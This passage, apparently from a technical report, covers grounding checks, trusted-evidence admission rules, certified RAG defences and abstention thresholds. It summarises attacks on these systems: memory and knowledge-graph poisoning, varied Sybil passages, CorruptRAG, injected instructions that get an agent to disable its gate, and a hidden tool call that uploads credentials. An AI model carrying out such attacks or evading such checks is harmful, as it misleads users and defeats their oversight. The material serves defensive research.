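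Adding evidence to the prompt may also fail for a more general reason. The evidence is only one influence on the answer, alongside everything in the weights, and the user receives the answer whether or not the model relied on the evidence. A grounding check runs after the model makes a claim and can stop that claim from reaching the user.

Ren tested Claude Sonnet with and without the proof check, giving it the same tools for reading tables each time. Ren altered figures in the tables so that they conflicted with what the model remembered, then asked it to compare values or say which way they had changed. Without the proof check, its answers matched the table in 80% to 90% of cases, and explicitly telling it to answer according to the table did not solve the problem. With the check, every answer matched the table, because the model could not prove an answer from a number it had only remembered.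 Each test had only 20 questions, but the guarantee comes from the design of the system and does not depend on the sample.

A language-model judge offers less protection than a graph lookup or a proof check, because it can ignore the evidence it is given, just as the model that wrote the answer can. Its verdict is still useful, since judging one claim against one passage is easier than writing a whole answer, and the operator can use a different model for it. But the operator has to test whether the evidence determines the judge's verdict, while in a graph lookup or a proof check the result depends on the evidence by design. Those two methods still rely on a language model to translate the claim correctly.

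## Which evidence can be trusted

A grounding check does not test whether its evidence is true. If an attacker has put a false claim into the evidence, even a check that works perfectly will approve the claim.

In the earlier example, an attacker's email gives a new bank account number for a supplier. If the agent that pays suppliers saves the number to memory, then searches that same memory to check it before the next payment, the check finds the planted entry and returns "supported". A saved summary of the email would seem to confirm the number, but both entries come from the attacker.

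Now suppose the check may count only the company's supplier register as evidence. The finance department signs each record in the register by using a secret key to compute a code from the record's text. Anyone with the corresponding public key can verify the code. If someone changes a single digit of the account number, the code no longer matches, and nobody can compute a new one without the secret key. The register still lists the old account, so the verdict is "refuted" and the agent abstains.

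*Distance from the Truth* (2026), a paper on vetting merchants, points out that signed records and tamper-evident logs help show where a record came from and whether anyone has altered it, but cannot make a false entry true. If the attacker phones the finance department and persuades a clerk to enter the new account, the department will sign a false record and the payment will pass the check.

### Faithfulness and truth

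A claim is faithful to a source if the source supports it, and true if it matches the world. A grounding check tests only faithfulness, so it can accept a false claim, such as a planted account number that an agent repeats from its memory. It can also reject a true claim, as when a model ignores a poisoned document and answers correctly from what it learned in training.

Wang and Wu (2026), in *PAGR*, a mathematical design for retrieval systems, prove when faithfulness guarantees truth. Let *E* be the facts taken directly from admitted sources, and let Cl(*E*) be those facts plus everything that a fixed set of inference rules derives from them. Let *M* be the set of true facts. Then

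if *E* ⊆ *M* and every rule is valid, Cl(*E*) ⊆ *M*.

The proof proceeds one derivation at a time, because a valid rule applied to true facts gives another true fact. But it assumes that *E* contains only true facts, and a single planted falsehood breaks that assumption. If an attacker plants the false claim that a drug blocks an enzyme, and by a valid rule blocking that enzyme treats a disease, the system will certify that the drug treats the disease, with every step of the derivation correct. Wang and Wu therefore use "ground truth" to mean certified under a stated evidence protocol and set of rules, not true in any deeper sense.

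### Admission rules

An admission rule determines what may count as evidence. The simplest kind is a list of curated sources, such as official registers or peer-reviewed journals. Wang and Wu also classify each statement. A "base" fact comes directly from an admitted source, a "derived" fact has a checkable derivation from base facts, and everything else is a hypothesis, including anything a language model proposes. No similarity score or model output can turn a hypothesis into a fact. Under this rule, the paying agent could not use its own summary of the email as evidence.

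Attackers can also get false claims into curated sources. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (2024), Yang, Xu and colleagues built a knowledge graph of drugs, diseases and genes from 3,818,528 medical papers. Scientists use such graphs to look for treatments. Software extracts relations from the papers as links, then ranks every drug by its relevance to a disease. To promote a drug, the researchers picked a missing link that would raise its rank without looking suspicious, had ChatGPT write an abstract implying that link, and rewrote the abstract with a biomedical language model. Adding one such abstract was enough to move the drug into the top ten for 71.3% of the drug–disease pairs that started in the top 1,000.

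A graph built from preprints, which are not peer reviewed, was easier to poison than one of the same size built from peer-reviewed articles. But larger and more varied graphs were harder to poison, so an operator who admits only a few excellent sources loses some protection. Rare and new drugs were the most vulnerable, and curated sources probably contain the least information about them. A strict filter for suspicious links made the attack much less effective, but 78.2% of the fake abstracts got past a strict detector based on GPT-4.

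Alber and colleagues built their medical check on a graph drawn from PubMed. The graph was safe in their experiment because they planted the false articles in the model's training data, not in PubMed. But if an attacker got a fraudulent paper into PubMed, it could reach both the training data and the graph. The model might then learn the falsehood, and the check would approve it.

The 71.3% figure does not show how likely this is, because it measures a drug's rank, while the medical check only looks for a matching link. In a more relevant experiment, Yang and colleagues replaced the drug and disease in real abstracts with a pair that had no link in the graph. At least 30% of these pairs gained a link with each of four extraction methods. Neither group tried such an attack on the graph Alber and colleagues used. Journal review would stop some fake papers, and the graph's builders could require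 several independent papers for each link.

Attackers can also exploit the images in evidence stores that combine images with text. In *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) made imperceptible changes to medical images so that systems would retrieve the false text stored with them. This did not require predicting users' questions. Because models can correct obvious medical errors, the researchers used the natural ambiguity of diagnosis to keep the false text plausible.

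### Agreement among independent sources

A check can require two sources to support a claim. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an attacker has corrupted any given source. If the sources are independent, the chance that both are corrupt is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. Now suppose that a fifth of pairs share one origin, such as the same press release. Whoever corrupts the origin corrupts both sources, so the chance for these pairs is still 5%. Overall, it is

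0.8 × 0.25% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.2%

This is nearly five times the figure for independent sources, and five-sixths of it comes from pairs with a shared origin. Shared origins matter even more when fewer sources are corrupt. If 1% of sources are corrupt, the chance is 0.01% for independent pairs but about 0.21% when a fifth of pairs share an origin, which is 21 times as high.

The 0.25% figure also holds only if the two sources are corrupted independently. An attacker who wants a particular claim accepted will try to plant it in both. The sources therefore need separate access controls as well as separate authors, so that one stolen password or one careless editor cannot compromise both.

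It is often impossible to tell from the text whether two sources are independent. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proves this with two reports that agree, each of which is right with probability 0.7. If one is a copy of the other, the claim they share is still only 70% likely to be true. If they are independent, and both answers were equally likely beforehand, the probability is

0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 84.5%

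The reports can have exactly the same wording in both cases, so no method that uses only their text can always give the right probability.

Attackers can make poisoned passages more effective and harder to filter by varying their wording. In *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, Lee and Kim (2026) gave a model ten passages per question, six of which supported the same false answer. The model gave that answer to 4.0% of questions when the six were near-copies and 22.8% when their wording varied. A filter for overlapping words caught all the groups of near-copies and none of the varied ones. A filter that compared embeddings caught 85.8% of the varied groups but also flagged 1.8% of honest passage pairs on the same topic. Loosening its threshold raised these figures to 98.6% and 12.1%. Near-copies still did damage, since the model answered fewer than a fifth of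 questions correctly with either kind of poison.

Operators therefore need provenance records to count sources properly. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models give more weight to a claimed source even when nothing authenticates it, so these records must come from outside the text. Provenance records can show that two documents share an origin, but Bara points out that the records cannot rule out a shared origin that was never recorded.

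Reports with a shared origin are not always worthless, because each may pick up something the others missed. In Bara's model, *m* reports whose errors have correlation *ρ* are worth

*m* / (1 + *ρ*(*m* − 1))

independent reports. However large *m* becomes, this never exceeds 1/*ρ*. The formula is exact only for normally distributed errors that are all equally correlated.

Bara tested the idea by having a small language model estimate a fictional company's revenue from a memo, then combining the estimates as if they were independent. With one estimate, the calculated 95% interval contained the true figure 94.0% of the time. With 32 estimates from the same memo, it contained the true figure only 26.3% of the time. The estimates shared the memo's error and many of the model's reading mistakes. Bara's measurements imply a correlation of about 0.81, at which 32 estimates are worth about 1.2 independent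 ones. When each of 16 estimates came from a different memo, treating them as independent worked well. *Split the Labor* (2026) proposes a similar discount for groups of sources with the same author or document history, but describes its grouping rule as untested.

A simpler rule is to count each source once, but this can discard real evidence. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave models three reports from each of two sources and compared the models' answers with the exact probability. The rule was correct when the reports from a source were pure copies. When the reports' errors were independent, telling Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to count each source once moved their answers further from the exact probability. Both models followed the instruction almost perfectly, so the rule itself caused the larger error. Counting each source once is still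 a sensible default against poisoning, because an attacker can produce any number of reports, and undercounting honest ones mainly leads to more abstention.

### Limits on any one document's influence

A system can also limit how much any one document affects the answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, which has the model answer the question separately from each retrieved passage or small group of passages, and then combines the answers. A planted passage can therefore affect only the answer from its own group.

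For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG takes a majority vote. Suppose it retrieves ten passages, and the attacker can add one, which pushes out the lowest-ranked. Of the nine remaining honest passages, six answer "Everest", two answer "K2", and one gives no answer. The planted passage can raise the count for K2 only to three, so Everest wins whatever the attacker writes. In general, the attacker can't change the result if the winner's lead among the honest passages is greater than the number of planted ones. With three planted passages, only seven honest ones remain. If they split five to two, the attacker can force a tie, so there is no guarantee.

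Free-text answers are harder to count because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Everest" are different strings. One version of RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer, keeps those that appear in enough answers, and asks the model to answer from these keywords alone. With the settings for short questions, a keyword must appear in at least two answers when ten are usable, so a single planted passage cannot introduce a new keyword. Another version adds up the probabilities that the separate runs give to each possible next token. If the leading token is not far enough ahead, the model can use the token it would choose without any passages.

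The certificate is a lower bound on the quality of the answer to a particular question. It holds for any text the attacker writes, even if the attacker knows the whole system, as long as the number of planted passages stays within a stated limit. With one planted passage among ten, Xiang and colleagues certified correct answers to 69–71% of multiple-choice questions about recent news, depending on the model, but to only 26–38% of short-answer questions. RobustRAG did much better than these bounds in simulated attacks. For example, one model answered 72% of the short-answer questions correctly, although only 38% were certified. When half of the passages were planted, the certified share fell to zero.

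Calculating the certificate requires the honest passages and the correct answer, so researchers can use it to evaluate the system on test questions, but an operator cannot use it to check whether a live answer is safe. The method also requires useful honest passages to outnumber malicious ones. This condition usually failed in the main PoisonedRAG experiments because the attacker planted five passages and the system retrieved five.

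ReliabilityRAG, a later defence by Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), uses an entailment model to find contradictions between the answers drawn from each document, then keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other. If two sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked documents. The language model then reads the set together, which helps with longer answers. On a biography-writing task without an attack, GPT-4o-mini scored 80.1 out of 100 with ReliabilityRAG and 61.2 with RobustRAG.

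*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares the embeddings of many small subsets of the passages and selects one from the centre of the majority. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measures how each passage changes the internal state of a separate model and removes the outliers.

| Defence | What the proof guarantees | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG | A minimum answer quality for a given question | A limited number of planted passages, with enough honest agreement to outweigh them |
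| ReliabilityRAG | A chance of keeping a planted passage that approaches zero as the number retrieved grows | At most a fifth of passages planted, and few errors in finding contradictions |
| PRA-RAG | A limit on how far planted passages can move the embedding of the combined evidence | More than half of the subsets free of planted passages |
| RAGSentinel | Removal of every planted passage | Fewer than half of passages planted, with effects on the separate model that differ clearly from those of honest ones |

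PRA-RAG's condition is stricter than it looks, because three planted passages out of ten are enough to break it. Ten passages form 45 pairs. Two planted passages leave 28 of those pairs free of poison, which is a majority, but three leave only 21. The guarantee is also limited to the embedding, and the answer could in principle change even if the embedding moves only slightly.

All four defences depend on the share of poison among the retrieved passages, which can be high even when very little of the store is poisoned. Li, Guo and Xu (2026), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, planted three passages per question and had the system retrieve five. It retrieved all three planted passages for 52.9% of questions. When it retrieved at least one, the attack succeeded 51.2% of the time against both RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG, compared with 57.6% without a defence. The two defences also reduced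 accuracy on clean questions from 32.8% to 21.6%. These results don't contradict the certificates, because the attack often broke their assumptions.

Li and colleagues' own defence does nearly the opposite of a majority vote, removing a group of retrieved passages that closely resemble both each other and the question. This cut the attack's success rate to 16.7%, but accuracy on clean questions fell to 19.2%, because genuine passages about the same fact also resemble each other. Passages can agree because they are true or because they were coordinated, and the retrieved text alone may not show which. An operator could give one vote to each independent source instead of each passage, but would need to know reliably where each passage came from.

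The researchers also disagree about whether search rankings can be trusted. Xiang and colleagues treat rankings and dates as unreliable because attackers can manipulate them. Shen and colleagues argue that search engines have spent more than two decades making top positions hard to fake. This argument is reasonable for web search but doesn't apply to a company's document store, where an attacker can often get a passage to the top by repeating the expected question in it.

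### Old and missing records

A genuine record can be accurate when someone signs it and become false later. If the supplier really changes banks and nobody updates the register, the check will refute the correct account number and approve the old one. An old copy of the register still has a valid signature, so the check must also confirm that its copy is current. *Distance from the Truth* gives each recorded relationship an effective period. A check could treat a record outside its period as insufficient evidence, which would prompt someone to look for a newer one.

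Trusting a document just because it is the newest would be dangerous. Tan and colleagues describe an attack called CorruptRAG, in which the planted text presents the correct answer as outdated and a false one as the latest. An update should therefore replace a trusted record only if it comes from someone with authority over that record, whatever its date.

Strict admission rules also exclude some true claims. A new side effect may appear in patients' reports months before a journal publishes it, and small local organisations may have no entry in any curated source. The check should return "insufficient" for such claims. The operator can admit more sources to cover them, but an attacker might plant false evidence in any source added.

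### Who decides what counts as trusted

The mistakes and interests of whoever chooses the trusted sources affect every verdict. If a company checks its assistant's claims about a product against its own marketing material, the assistant can be faithful to that material and still mislead customers. A government could require chatbots to treat state media as trusted evidence. Wang and Wu recommend stating prominently what "ground truth" means in a system, especially on contested subjects. Users could then see whose account of the facts the system checks claims against.

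An operator should choose trusted sources separately for each kind of claim, since a medical journal is good evidence about a drug but not about a supplier's bank account. The choice is easier for some claims than for others. A company's administrators largely decide whether an employee has access to a database, so a register they control is close to a final authority on that question. Users are normally the best authority on their own preferences. No register can settle whether a drug works, and experts may disagree about the evidence.

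## When to abstain, and what it costs

A grounding check can mark a false claim as supported, so a system that releases every claim that passes will release some false ones. Withholding more claims reduces these errors but deprives users of some correct answers. How cautious the system should be depends on how much more harm a wrong answer does than a missing one.

### The break-even probability

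Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *c* points, and abstaining earns nothing. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, releasing it earns on average

*p* − *c*(1 − *p*)

The expected value of answering is zero or more when *p* ≥ *c*/(1 + *c*), where *p* is the probability that the answer is right and *c* is the harm of an error divided by the benefit of a right answer. If an error does as much harm as a right answer does good, *c* is 1 and the system should answer when *p* is at least 0.5. If an error does nine times as much harm, the threshold is 0.9.

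If abstaining earns *a* points, the threshold becomes (*a* + *c*)/(1 + *c*). *I-CALM* (2026) uses a prompt that offers a model 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, which raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7. When abstaining does harm, as when a doctor needs an answer urgently, *a* is negative and the threshold falls.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose adding this rule to the instructions of ordinary benchmarks. Under these instructions, a model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. (They give the penalty for *t* = 0.75 as 2, but their formula gives 3.) Most benchmarks set the penalty at zero, so a guess can only help. Of the ten popular benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Developers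 who compete on these scores therefore have a reason to build models that guess.

To apply the rule to a grounding check, the operator has to turn a verdict into a probability. The combined checker that Hobbs and Hinson tested accepted 82.5% of supported claims and let through 22.5% of unsupported ones. If 90% of a model's claims are supported, then 97% of those the checker accepts are too:

(0.9 × 0.825) / (0.9 × 0.825 + 0.1 × 0.225) = 0.97

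If only half of the model's claims are supported, the figure falls to 79%. With *c* = 9, the system should release an accepted claim in the first case but withhold it in the second. An attacker who gets a model to make more false claims therefore makes every "supported" verdict less reliable without changing the checker. The calculation also holds only if supported claims are true, which depends on the evidence.

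### Coverage and error

Coverage is the share of cases in which the system does not abstain. The error among released answers is the share of those answers that are wrong. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, define both with a function *g*, which is 1 when the system releases an answer and 0 when it abstains. If *ℓ* is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, then

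coverage = E[*g*], and error among released answers = E[*ℓg*] / E[*g*]

where E means the average over all cases. The made-up example below has 1,000 answers, 174 of them wrong, each with a confidence score. The system releases an answer if its score reaches the threshold.

| Threshold | Coverage | Wrong answers released | Error among released answers | Total points, *c* = 1 | Total points, *c* = 9 |
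|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 174 | 17.4% | 652 | −740 |
| 0.5 | 90% | 104 | 11.6% | 692 | −140 |
| 0.7 | 80% | 64 | 8.0% | 672 | 160 |
| 0.9 | 60% | 24 | 4.0% | 552 | 360 |
| 0.95 | 40% | 8 | 2.0% | 384 | 320 |

The best threshold in the table is 0.5 when *c* is 1 and 0.9 when *c* is 9, consistent with the rule. At 0.9, the system withholds 400 answers, of which 250 are right and 150 are wrong. Raising the threshold lowers the error rate only because answers with higher scores are right more often. If the scores were unrelated to accuracy, a higher threshold would only reduce coverage.

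### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

Operators rarely know in advance how a checker's scores relate to its errors, but they can measure this on past cases. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, show how to turn the measurement into a guarantee. The operator collects *n* cases and has people label each answer right or wrong. For any threshold, the operator can then count the wrong answers that the system would have released. The method chooses the lowest threshold for which

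(released errors + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

where *α* is the highest rate of released errors the operator will accept. With *n* = 199 and *α* = 5%, the left side is (released errors + 1)/200, so at most 9 errors are allowed. Ten would give 11/200, or 5.5%.

The extra 1 in the formula stands for the next case, which nobody has labelled yet. Suppose someone could see all 200 labels and chose the lowest threshold that released no more than 10 errors. If the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival was equally likely, the next case is no more likely than the others to be one of those errors, so its chance is at most 10/200, or 5%. The operator cannot see the next case's label, so the method counts that case as a released error and allows only 9 among the other 199. This gives a threshold at least as high as the one chosen with all the labels, and a higher threshold can only remove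 released errors.

The method needs no assumptions about how the model or the checker works, but a strict bound requires many labelled cases. With 18 cases, even a perfect record gives a bound of 1/19, or 5.3%, so a system with a 5% limit would have to abstain every time. A limit of 0.1% requires at least 999 cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on factual questions with a target average loss of 30%, where loss was based on how well the words of the answers matched. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average loss on new questions was 29.96%.

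The bound covers released errors as a share of all cases, including those in which the system abstains. If the system answers only half of the questions, a 5% bound allows 10% of its answers to be wrong. The original method cannot directly bound the error rate among released answers, because that rate does not always fall as the threshold rises. For example, if one answer in ten is wrong and it has the highest score, raising the threshold until only that answer remains increases the rate from 10% to 100%. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantees to measures that can either rise or fall as the threshold increases.

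*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the guarantee is an average over both the calibration data (the labelled cases) and the new case. The error rate for a single subject can therefore exceed 5%. If questions about one rare drug make up 1% of the total, the system could answer all of them wrongly and still stay within the bound. Poisoners often target subjects this narrow.

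### When an attacker changes the cases

The guarantee also lapses if new cases differ from the labelled ones, and an attacker can make sure that they do. Suppose the operator sets the threshold on ordinary traffic, and an attacker then causes 10% of new cases to be falsehoods that the checker scores highly. The expected rate of released errors can reach

0.9 × 5% + 10% = 14.5%

and every one of the attacker's cases gets through. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a general bound for changed cases, but it adds up the difference between the new case and every calibration case. In this example it is far above 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

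If the only change is that users ask more about one subject, the operator can correct for this by giving the calibration cases on that subject more weight. This works only if answers to the same question with the same confidence score are still right as often as before. Poisoning breaks that condition because answers that used to be right become wrong while the model's confidence stays high.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe calibration against the worst case in a defined set of changes. An operator could take a list of known attacks, try each one on every calibration case, and count an error if any attack caused the system to release a wrong answer. The resulting bound would cover the attacks on the list but not new ones. It would also depend on the labels, because if the labelers look up answers in a poisoned source, they will mark the attacker's falsehoods as right.

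### Claims, answers, memory writes and actions

A system can withhold a single claim and release the rest. The shop assistant in the earlier example could tell the customer that a return requires a receipt and add that it cannot confirm who pays the postage. But removing one claim can change the meaning of the others. If the system withholds a warning that two drugs interact, the remaining advice to take both looks safer than the original answer.

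Withholding the whole answer avoids this problem but reduces coverage much more. If an answer has ten claims, each with an independent 97% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.97¹⁰, or 74%. For 90% of such answers to be free of errors, each claim would need about a 99% chance of being right.

An agent should be cautious about saving text to memory mainly because text gains authority once saved, and the agent may copy it into further entries. Repeated use alone does not justify a higher threshold, because a false entry can affect many later answers but a true one is also useful many times. Withholding a write also does little harm if the user can supply the information again. The AWS guidance *AGENTSEC01-BP03 Monitor for hallucination propagation* recommends running a grounding check before an agent stores anything and setting higher thresholds for safety-critical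 uses. The system should save the check's result with each entry. If it later detects a fabrication, it should flag everything the agent wrote in that session and warn other agents that share the memory.

This advice is aimed at hallucination, so it protects against poisoning only if the operator checks entries against trusted evidence rather than the web page the agent has just read.

Actions usually need the highest threshold because some cannot be undone. Suppose that paying a supplier on time avoids a £100 late fee, while paying the wrong account loses £10,000. Then *c* is 100 and the threshold is about 99%. If the agent can instead spend £5 to have someone phone the supplier first, and still pay on time, abstaining is worth £95, or 0.95 of a right payment. The threshold rises to (0.95 + 100)/101, or 99.95%, so the agent should nearly always ask for the call. The check also has to examine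 the action itself, because the agent's reply may not mention it, as with the hidden tool call in *SilentCall*.

### Whether models abstain by themselves

A model that recognised when it lacked evidence would leave less work for a separate check. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether models do this, using three sets of questions and retrieved documents. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge whether the documents were sufficient, meaning that they contained enough information for a plausible answer. Its judgements agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples.

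When the documents were insufficient, the models often answered wrongly instead of abstaining. Supplying documents also made them abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of this drop is desirable, because the documents answered many of the questions. But Joren and colleagues suggest that having any text may make a model more confident.

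Abstaining whenever the documents are insufficient would be too strict, because the leading models still answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient documents correctly. They sometimes knew the missing fact or had a good chance of guessing it. The sufficiency label also doesn't defend against poisoning, because documents that clearly state a wrong answer are sufficient by definition. A well-written planted passage would therefore count in favour of answering.

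*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer as asked, such as what dose to give a dog whose weight the user has not mentioned. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Training for step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average in two models, compared with the versions they were built from. The reasoning models often noted in their working that information was missing, then invented it and gave a firm answer. Instructions describing when to abstain helped but did not solve the problem.

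Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, found that reasoning models can hold information about whether a problem is answerable even when it does not affect their answer. Probes on five small reasoning models distinguished answerable maths problems from unanswerable ones with accuracy mostly above 80% by the end of the reasoning. The researchers then monitored this signal and steered the model towards abstaining when it indicated that a problem was unanswerable. Qwen3-14B's abstention rate on unanswerable problems rose from 54% to 78%, while accuracy on answerable ones fell from 66.6% to 65.0%. The method helps when a problem lacks necessary information, but a model that has learned a false fact may show no such signal.

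### Current frontier models

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 factual questions. Its index subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones and counts abstentions as zero, which is the decision rule with *c* = 1. In November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Gemini 3 Pro led with 13. The top score was 33 in an early 2026 version of Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, and Gemini 4 Carbon led a later Artificial Analysis ranking with 54.

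The index and the share of right answers are enough to estimate the other columns below.

| Model | Index | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Error among released answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 5 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 46% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13 | 53% | 40% | 7% | 43% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 24% |

The newer models make fewer errors mainly because they know more, and do not abstain especially often. Claude Fable 5.1 abstained on only about a third of the questions it did not get right, whereas Claude 4.1 Opus abstained on about half. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports a similar pattern in a single update. Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8 but answered more often when unsure. The share of its failures that were wrong answers rather than abstentions rose by 14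 points to 50%.

When *c* is 1, a model should answer if it is at least 50% sure, so frequent guessing can be a good strategy on this benchmark. With *c* = 9, Claude Fable 5.1's answers would score 68 − 9 × 22 = −130 points per 100 questions, far worse than abstaining on all of them. The model might have answered fewer questions if it had known about the higher penalty, but an operator should not assume that a leading model is cautious enough for medical or financial use.

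Web search makes models more accurate, but their answers still need checking because a real citation is weak evidence that the source supports the claim. On HalluHard, a benchmark of three-turn conversations about law, medicine, research and programming, Claude Opus 4.5 gave incorrect information in about 60% of cases without search and 30% with it, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*. On the research questions, search cut the rate of faulty references to 7%, but the cited source still did not support the content in 29.5% of cases.

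### Abstaining on the basis of evidence

Two studies from 2026 let a system abstain after comparing a claim with evidence. In *Rethinking LLM Verification*, Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1 judge each option in 1,000 multiple-choice medical questions as true, false or unknown. The models used either their own knowledge or a supplied chain of reasoning based on a medical knowledge graph.

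| Model and evidence | Coverage | Accuracy of released verdicts | Accuracy when forced to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, own knowledge | 97.9% | 89.7% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5, supplied reasoning | 96.8% | 96.0% | 95.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1, own knowledge | 99.7% | 84.5% | 84.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1, supplied reasoning | 96.4% | 94.0% | 93.7% |

Outside evidence improved accuracy far more than abstention did. Abstaining never raised accuracy by more than a percentage point, because the models rarely abstained. The evidence may have been unusually good, since the reasoning in the dataset was built from questions paired with their correct answers.

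Letting GPT-5.5 abstain also reduced the share of all options it got right, from 95.6% to 92.9% with the supplied reasoning. It withheld 3.2% of its verdicts. If its other verdicts stayed the same, about 84% of the withheld ones would have been right. By the decision rule, withholding them was a mistake if *c* is 1 but sensible if *c* is 9.

Ranjan and colleagues then used abstention to trigger a lookup. The model first wrote its own reasoning and judged each option against it. If it marked any option as unknown, the system fetched definitions and synonyms from SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary, and the model judged all the options again. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 92.0% to 96.2%, and it answered nearly every question. This recovers coverage efficiently, but the lookup happens only if the model marks an option as unknown. A model that had learned a false medical claim would probably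 write reasoning that agreed with the claim and mark the option as true, so the system would never consult SNOMED CT.

Abdaljalil and colleagues built a system in which a language model breaks a scientific claim into conditions and a separate entailment model compares each one with the evidence. A fixed rule then combines the results, and the system abstains if its confidence is too low. The researchers conclude that deciding when to abstain matters more than which model writes the conditions, and report that abstention often halves the error rate.

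Their own results are less favourable at high coverage. On PubMedQA, withholding the least confident fifth of answers slightly raised the error rate among the rest for all six models they tested. With GPT-5.2, it rose from 65% to 65.6%. This may be partly because the system uses the confidence score of whichever essential condition has the clearest evidence. It can therefore give a high score to a claim that a drug is safe for children because the evidence clearly covers the drug, even if none of it covers children. Using the score of the least certain condition might work better.

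On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the same step cut the error from about 60% to 51%. But a version that always gave a non-committal verdict scored 100%, and a version forced to commit scored 0%. This suggests that every claim in the test was labelled "not enough information", either by design or by mistake. The SciFact results are therefore weak evidence of how abstention would work on a normal mix of claims.

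### Trained abstention and external gates

Developers can train a model to abstain, or an operator can put a separate program, called a gate, between the model and the user. *R-Tuning* (2023), an early example of the training approach, fine-tuned models to follow each answer with a statement of whether they were sure of it. Such training adds little computation to each answer and works even on subjects on which nobody has collected evidence.

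A model trained to abstain has to judge what it knows, and other training can distort that judgment. Kalai and colleagues point to GPT-4, whose confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after pretraining but less closely after reinforcement learning. AWS lists relying on a model's own report of its uncertainty as a common mistake, because the report can sound confident even when the content is invented. Poisoning makes this worse, because a model trained to abstain when unsure would probably still assert implanted facts. Those that Slocum and colleagues studied mostly survived direct challenges.

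A gate does not have to rely on the model's confidence, and the operator can change its threshold without retraining anything. Joren and colleagues tested both a gate and fine-tuning. Their gate combined the model's confidence with a label for whether the documents were sufficient. At most levels of coverage, it was at least as accurate as confidence alone, with gains of up to 10 percentage points. Fine-tuning models on examples with "I don't know" as the answer was less reliable. The fine-tuned models often gave more correct answers, but they still answered wrongly more often than they abstained, and some versions of Mistral 3 abstained more while answering fewer questions correctly.

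Gates also have drawbacks. Searching for evidence on each claim and comparing the claim with it takes time and money. False alarms can block much of what a model writes, as in the medical check by Alber and colleagues, and an attacker may try to cause them deliberately, as the next section explains. A gate works well with a model that can abstain on its own, because the gate doesn't need to search when the model gives no answer, and it can block a confident claim that the trusted evidence does not support.

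The gate also has to be outside the agent's control. If the agent decides when to call the gate, or can edit its threshold or list of trusted sources, an injected instruction could make the agent skip or disable it. A safer design puts the gate in separate code that every answer, memory write and action must pass through, and that the agent has no permission to change.

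## Attacks the check misses, and attacks that exploit abstention

A grounding check can stop an attack only if the attack leads the model to state something false. For example, a check against good medical evidence can catch a poisoned model's false warning about a safe drug. But if a poisoned agent uploads a user's credentials without mentioning it, the reply contains no false sentence for the check to catch. Some attackers also want to stop the system from answering, and abstention produces that result.

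The table shows how well the check works against each kind of poisoning, assuming that the check reads only the text of the answer and that the trusted evidence is sound (except in the row on poisoned evidence). Most of the results are inferred from how the check works, because few experiments have tested it directly against poisoning.

| Attack | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| False public fact learned in training | Caught, if the evidence covers the subject | The trusted source contradicts the claim or does not support it |
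| False fact in a retrieved document or a memory | Caught, if the evidence covers the subject | The planted text does not count as evidence |
| False fact on a subject with few reliable sources | Partly caught | The system withholds the claim, but also withholds true claims on the subject |
| Falsehood planted in the trusted evidence too | Missed | The check finds support for it |
| Gibberish or a changed language | Missed | The output makes no claim, or makes true claims in the wrong language |
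| Compliance with harmful requests | Missed | Harmful instructions can be accurate |
| Unsafe code | Missed | Code can do what the user asked and still have a security hole |
| Hidden tool call | Missed | The reply need not mention the call |
| Poisoned procedure or false precedent | Partly caught | The check can test an address or a name in it, but most steps assert nothing |
| Invented user preference | Partly caught | No outside record can settle it |
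| True but selective answer | Missed | Every sentence has support |
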